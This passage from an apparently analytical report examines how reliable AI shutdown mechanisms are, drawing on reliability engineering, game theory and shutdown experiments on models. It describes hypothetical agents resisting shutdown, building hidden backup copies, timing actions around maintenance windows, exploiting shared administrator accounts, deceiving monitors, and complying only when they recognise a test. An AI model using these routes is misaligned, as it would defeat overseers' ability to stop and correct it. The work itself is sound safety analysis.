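| Indifferent to the press | None, for the same reason | No, but the press must not be certain |
| Neutral | None; the weights its trainers chose decide the matter | Yes, in the agent's own estimate |

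Only the shutdown-seeking agent has a threshold that better engineering could plausibly reach. With r at 0.1, the two-channel reactor trip (q = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴) would be reliable enough to remove the incentive to build a backup for an agent that valued being off at up to about 4,600 times what it would give up to build one. The developer would have to know that ratio to choose a target, and nobody knows how to measure it.

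A lower q does discourage an ordinary maximizer from preparing for a failed trip, but not from copying itself.

### How an agent could change q

These thresholds treat q as a fixed property of the equipment. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, explain why that assumption fails against an opponent that adapts. One of their examples from terrorism is anthrax sent by post. If every American post office had installed sterilizing equipment, attackers might have used a courier company instead. An analyst who assumed they wouldn't change their plans would have greatly overestimated the benefit of sterilization.

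They also criticize a formula that American security agencies have used, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. If attackers prefer vulnerable targets, multiplying the averages can badly underestimate the risk. Multiplying d by q has the same weakness.

Suppose a trip's failure probability q is 0.001 for 99% of the year and 0.1 during maintenance, the other 1%. Its average q is about 0.002. If shutdown becomes necessary about once in ten years, at a random time, the yearly chance of an unprotected demand is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. An agent that knows the maintenance schedule could raise that chance fiftyfold, to 10⁻², without tampering with the trip, by doing whatever makes shutdown necessary only during maintenance.

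Acting on a risk estimate can also make it wrong. Bier, Cox and Azaiez point out that a defender who rates a threat as high may guard the target so well that nobody attacks it, while a low rating makes an attack more likely. Similarly, a company that trusted its figure for q might stop looking for surviving copies once the log recorded a successful trip. For such reasons, Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, treat this kind of risk as a problem for game theory rather than decision theory.

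Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, gives a formula in which reliability depends on both sides' efforts. If the defender puts effort t into a component and the attacker puts in T, the component works with probability

tᵐ / (tᵐ + Tᵐ),

where m measures how decisive a difference in effort is. With m = 1, the defender needs 999 times the attacker's effort to bring the failure probability down to 10⁻³. With m = 2, about 32 times is enough, but an attacker who then doubles its effort raises the failure probability to 4 × 10⁻³. Nobody knows the right m for an AI system's off switch, so the formula can't supply a value for q. It does make clear that a q measured against an agent that wasn't trying says little about one that is.

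Hausken finds that the arrangement of the components determines whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. An attacker can disable a series system by defeating any one component it chooses, but has to defeat every component of a parallel system. A shutdown system usually contains both arrangements. A monitor has to detect the problem, someone has to give the command, and the equipment has to act, so an agent can prevent shutdown by blocking any one of these steps. But if either of two switches can cut the power, the agent has to defeat both.

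The weakest part determines the outcome when the parts are steps in a chain, but not when they are redundant channels, unless those channels share something. Hausken's model assumes independent components and treats parts that depend strongly on each other as one. Two shutdown commands that run under the same administrator account would count as a single component, because an agent that controlled the account could block both. An agent, like the intruders who planted Triton, could look for such shared causes of failure, whereas worn valves share them by accident.

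In a chapter of *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, Guikema reviews work on dividing a defence budget. If a well-informed attacker can strike once at a series system, which fails when any component fails, the best defence makes every component equally hard to defeat. Suppose a shutdown system's monitor misses one problem in a hundred, its power switch fails one time in a thousand and its command fails one time in ten thousand. Improving the switch would not help against an agent that planned to deceive the monitor.

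The studies Guikema reviews also suggest that defence is harder when the attacker knows what protects the system. A company could try to hide the details of its shutdown trip from the agent, but this might not work for long if the agent maintained the company's software. Choosing at random which monitor to use each day would be more robust, because the agent could know the method without knowing that day's choice.

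Protecting one route can also make another more attractive. Guikema describes evidence that terrorists turned from hijackings to assassinations when governments made hijacking harder. An agent that found its switch too hard to sabotage might build a copy instead, particularly since a copy serves part of the same purpose. Hardening the switch alone could then reduce recorded failures to trip while leaving more copies running.

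Bier, Cox and Azaiez acknowledge that game-theoretic models can assume unrealistically rational players and have predicted people's behaviour poorly in many experiments. They favour a simpler approach, in which the defender chooses its protections assuming that the attacker will see them and make the best response. The incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 don't show that current agents plan against their off switches, but this is a sensible way to design a trip even if the agent turns out to be harmless. Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025), in *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*, similarly consider engineering measures insufficient against intelligent adversaries, because those measures assume passive failure.

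### Layers that fail together

AI developers often hope to make up for unreliable safety techniques by using several at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰. If they always fail under the same conditions, the probability is 0.1, so the other nine add no protection.

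A small amount of dependence removes most of the benefit. If 5% of each technique's failures disable all ten, as in the beta-factor model, the combined failure probability is about 0.005. That is twenty times lower than for a single technique, but fifty million times higher than if the failures were independent.

Dung and Mai compare seven methods of training or building AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, and they share five of those conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system generalized dangerously to new situations.

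Dung and Mai make clear that the comparison rests on judgements rather than measurements, and it concerns alignment methods rather than off switches. Still, it is a good reason to doubt a shutdown plan that relies on an agent trained to stop and a similar model trained to notice if it doesn't. A relay that cuts the power has different weaknesses from both. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping other methods in reserve, including Thornley's neutral agents, in case resistance to shutdown becomes a serious problem.

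### Counting copies

A target for one instance of an agent can be far too weak for a thousand. If each of n instances survives a shutdown attempt with probability q, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| q for each instance | 10 instances | 1,000 instances | 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
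| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

Keeping the overall chance of a failure at 10⁻³ across a thousand instances requires a q of about 10⁻⁶ for each. That is ten times lower than the bottom of the SIL 4 band, so a company could not claim it for any single shutdown system. The company could instead shut everything down with one system, then use a separate one to stop any instances still running. If each system failed one time in a thousand, the chance of both failing would be 10⁻⁶, but only if the failures were independent.

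If the thousand trips are perfectly correlated, so that they all work or all fail, the chance that any instance survives drops from 63% to 0.1%, but a failure leaves all thousand running. The expected number of survivors is one whether the trips are correlated or independent.

Which case is worse depends on what a single survivor can do. If it can quickly make more copies, a 63% chance of at least one survivor is terrible. If people can easily find and stop one stray instance but not a thousand, the correlated case may be worse. Real systems probably have both independent and correlated failures, because separate machines have separate hardware faults but copies of one model are likely to ignore the same shutdown requests. With q at 10⁻³ and 5% of failures common to all instances, the chance of at least one survivor is still about 61%, and the chance that every instance survives is 5 × 10⁻⁵.

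By the same reasoning, the claim that no reliability target deters an ordinary maximizer from building a backup applies only to a copy that people can't reach. In the earlier example, there was a 50% chance that shutdown would be needed, a surviving copy was worth 100 to the agent, and building it reduced the agent's payoff by 1. The copy is worth building only if it has at least a 2% chance of escaping when people shut down the original and hunt for copies.

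If people find 99% of copies and the shutdown trip for each one fails one time in a thousand, a copy escapes about 1.1% of the time and the agent doesn't build it. If people find only 90%, a copy escapes about 10% of the time and the agent does build it, and would even if trips never failed. For this agent, a target for the share of copies people can find would matter much more than a lower trip failure rate, q.

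### How many trials a target requires

Suppose testers try to shut a system down n times and it stops every time. If the trials are independent and each attempt fails with probability q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit on q, which is close to 3/n. Showing that q is no more than 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is a single failure. Showing the 10⁻⁶ that a thousand copies would need takes about three million trials without a failure.

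Published tests of AI models are much smaller. Gemini complied in all 1,000 of Google DeepMind's runs, which gives an upper limit on q of about 0.003. *ShutdownMod* ran 9,000 tests on each model, so even a perfect score would have shown only that q was below about 0.0003 under the conditions of the test.

Running 30,000 trials isn't hard in principle. If each took an hour, a thousand machines could finish in 30 hours, and they could run three million trials in about four months. Reactor operators can't collect that many trials because reactors trip far too rarely.

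Older work on software is more pessimistic because it concerns stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in ten hours. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Testing takes this long partly because such a system handles about ten inputs a second, any of which could make it fail. If a system received one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, testing for the same target would take 16 days.

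An off switch is closer to the second system, since people rarely use it. But a tenth of a second is only long enough to test its simplest part. Testing whether an agent stops halfway through a long task, and whether anything it started also stops, takes far longer.

Testing the layers separately doesn't avoid the problem. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, they jointly miss one in ten thousand only if their mistakes are independent. In an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this can happen even when the versions have nothing in common, because some inputs are hard for any program. To show that two monitors jointly miss at most one dangerous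 action in ten thousand, testers would have to run both on the same 30,000 cases.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. If the requirement is an even chance of lasting a million hours, 1,000 hours of testing barely helps, and the observer can conclude that the program meets the requirement only by almost believing so before the test.

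A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if n earlier products from the same method all met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five generations of models all shut down properly, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of doing the same. This estimate is generous because it treats the generations as alike, and a new model may be the first that can find its off switch.

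A repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired system except another long run without failures. A company that updated its model every month would need 30,000 new trials every month, unless it could show that the update didn't affect shutdown.

### When a system can recognize a test

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of any prediction from test results, and it is difficult to meet even with ordinary software. A model that can recognize a test might behave differently during it, and more trials would not correct for that.

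Suppose a model always stops in tests, but recognizes one in a hundred real shutdowns as real and resists those. Its true q is 0.01, but testers would put the upper limit on q at 10⁻⁴ after 30,000 perfect trials and at 10⁻⁶ after three million.

Gemini speculated that a shutdown message might be part of a puzzle, which may have made it look less reliable in Google DeepMind's experiment than it would be in real use. A model that complied because it suspected a test would look more reliable than it would be in real use. That error is harder to notice because people rarely investigate a test that a model passes.

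Shutdown drills during ordinary work would help show reliability. If a company ran a thousand agents and shut each one down at a random time every week, it would have 52,000 real shutdowns a year. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure probability for that kind of shutdown would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The agents could not dismiss these shutdowns as tests, because they would be real. But an agent that expected to restart an hour later might treat a permanent shutdown differently, and practising permanent shutdowns 52,000 times would probably be impractical.

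Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study when good shutdown behaviour in one setting carries over to a similar one. Their first result starts from a setting where every agent whose reward is within some margin of the best possible shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, every agent within half that margin of the best then shuts down within N + 1 steps.

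The result requires that no other state in the new setting closely resembles shutdown. Without that condition, an arbitrarily small change can produce an agent that never shuts down. In the counterexample, the agent enters a state where it does and earns almost nothing but has a small chance of escaping at each step. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". A practical version would be an agent that schedules its own restart and then goes silent.

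The second result applies to fixed models, including language models, and limits how fast the chance of shutdown can fall as the setting changes. For small enough changes, each unit of change lowers that chance by at most

[1/(1 − λ)] × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)] × (the number of shutdown states).

Here λ is a number below 1 that is higher when the agent tends to take longer to reach shutdown. If λ is 0.9 and there is one shutdown state, the limit is 110. The total change would then have to be below about 9 × 10⁻⁷ to ensure that the new setting adds no more than 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability. That total includes changes in the model's inputs and every difference in how the environment responds to the agent. Gunter and colleagues accept that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful.

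They also expect the problem to get worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling tests from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart and the guarantee will be weaker. Researchers can measure that distance, which could help them notice when a test result no longer applies.

Both results count an agent as safe if it shuts down eventually, even if it resists first. This would be little use to a company that needed a system to stop within a minute. However, the framework lets researchers define shutdown to require that the agent has left no remote subagents running. A test using this definition would cover backups as well as the original, although Gunter and colleagues note that such subagents may be hard to quantify in practice.

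### What laws and standards ask for

Lawmakers have begun to address AI systems that escape human control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, describe three examples. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a systemic risk that companies have to assess and reduce. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

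These duties concern loss of control in general and set no limit on q. The EU's AI Act addresses off switches more directly. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. That provision doesn't limit how often the control may fail.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of loss of control includes a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" or operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. The second criterion might cover a copy that kept running after the original had stopped. Other definitions differ on whether people must have lost any clear way to regain control. If staff found and deleted a surviving copy within an hour, the event could count as loss of control under only some definitions. Regulators would have to settle on a definition before they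 could compare companies' failure rates.

A company could apply the numerical SIL bands in IEC 61508 to a relay that cuts the power to its servers, but they would be harder to apply to the agent's own behaviour. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, the strictest band, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

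A numerical rule for AI systems would also have to specify what the number covers. If a regulator required a q of 10⁻³ "per system", a company with a thousand instances could test one of them 3,000 times, meet the requirement, and still have a 63% chance that at least one instance would survive a general shutdown. A limit on the chance that anything keeps running would be more useful, provided the company also had to look for unauthorized copies.

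Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. An agent that can't open accounts or rent servers would have a much harder time building a backup. That added difficulty deters an ordinary maximizer, while lowering q does not.
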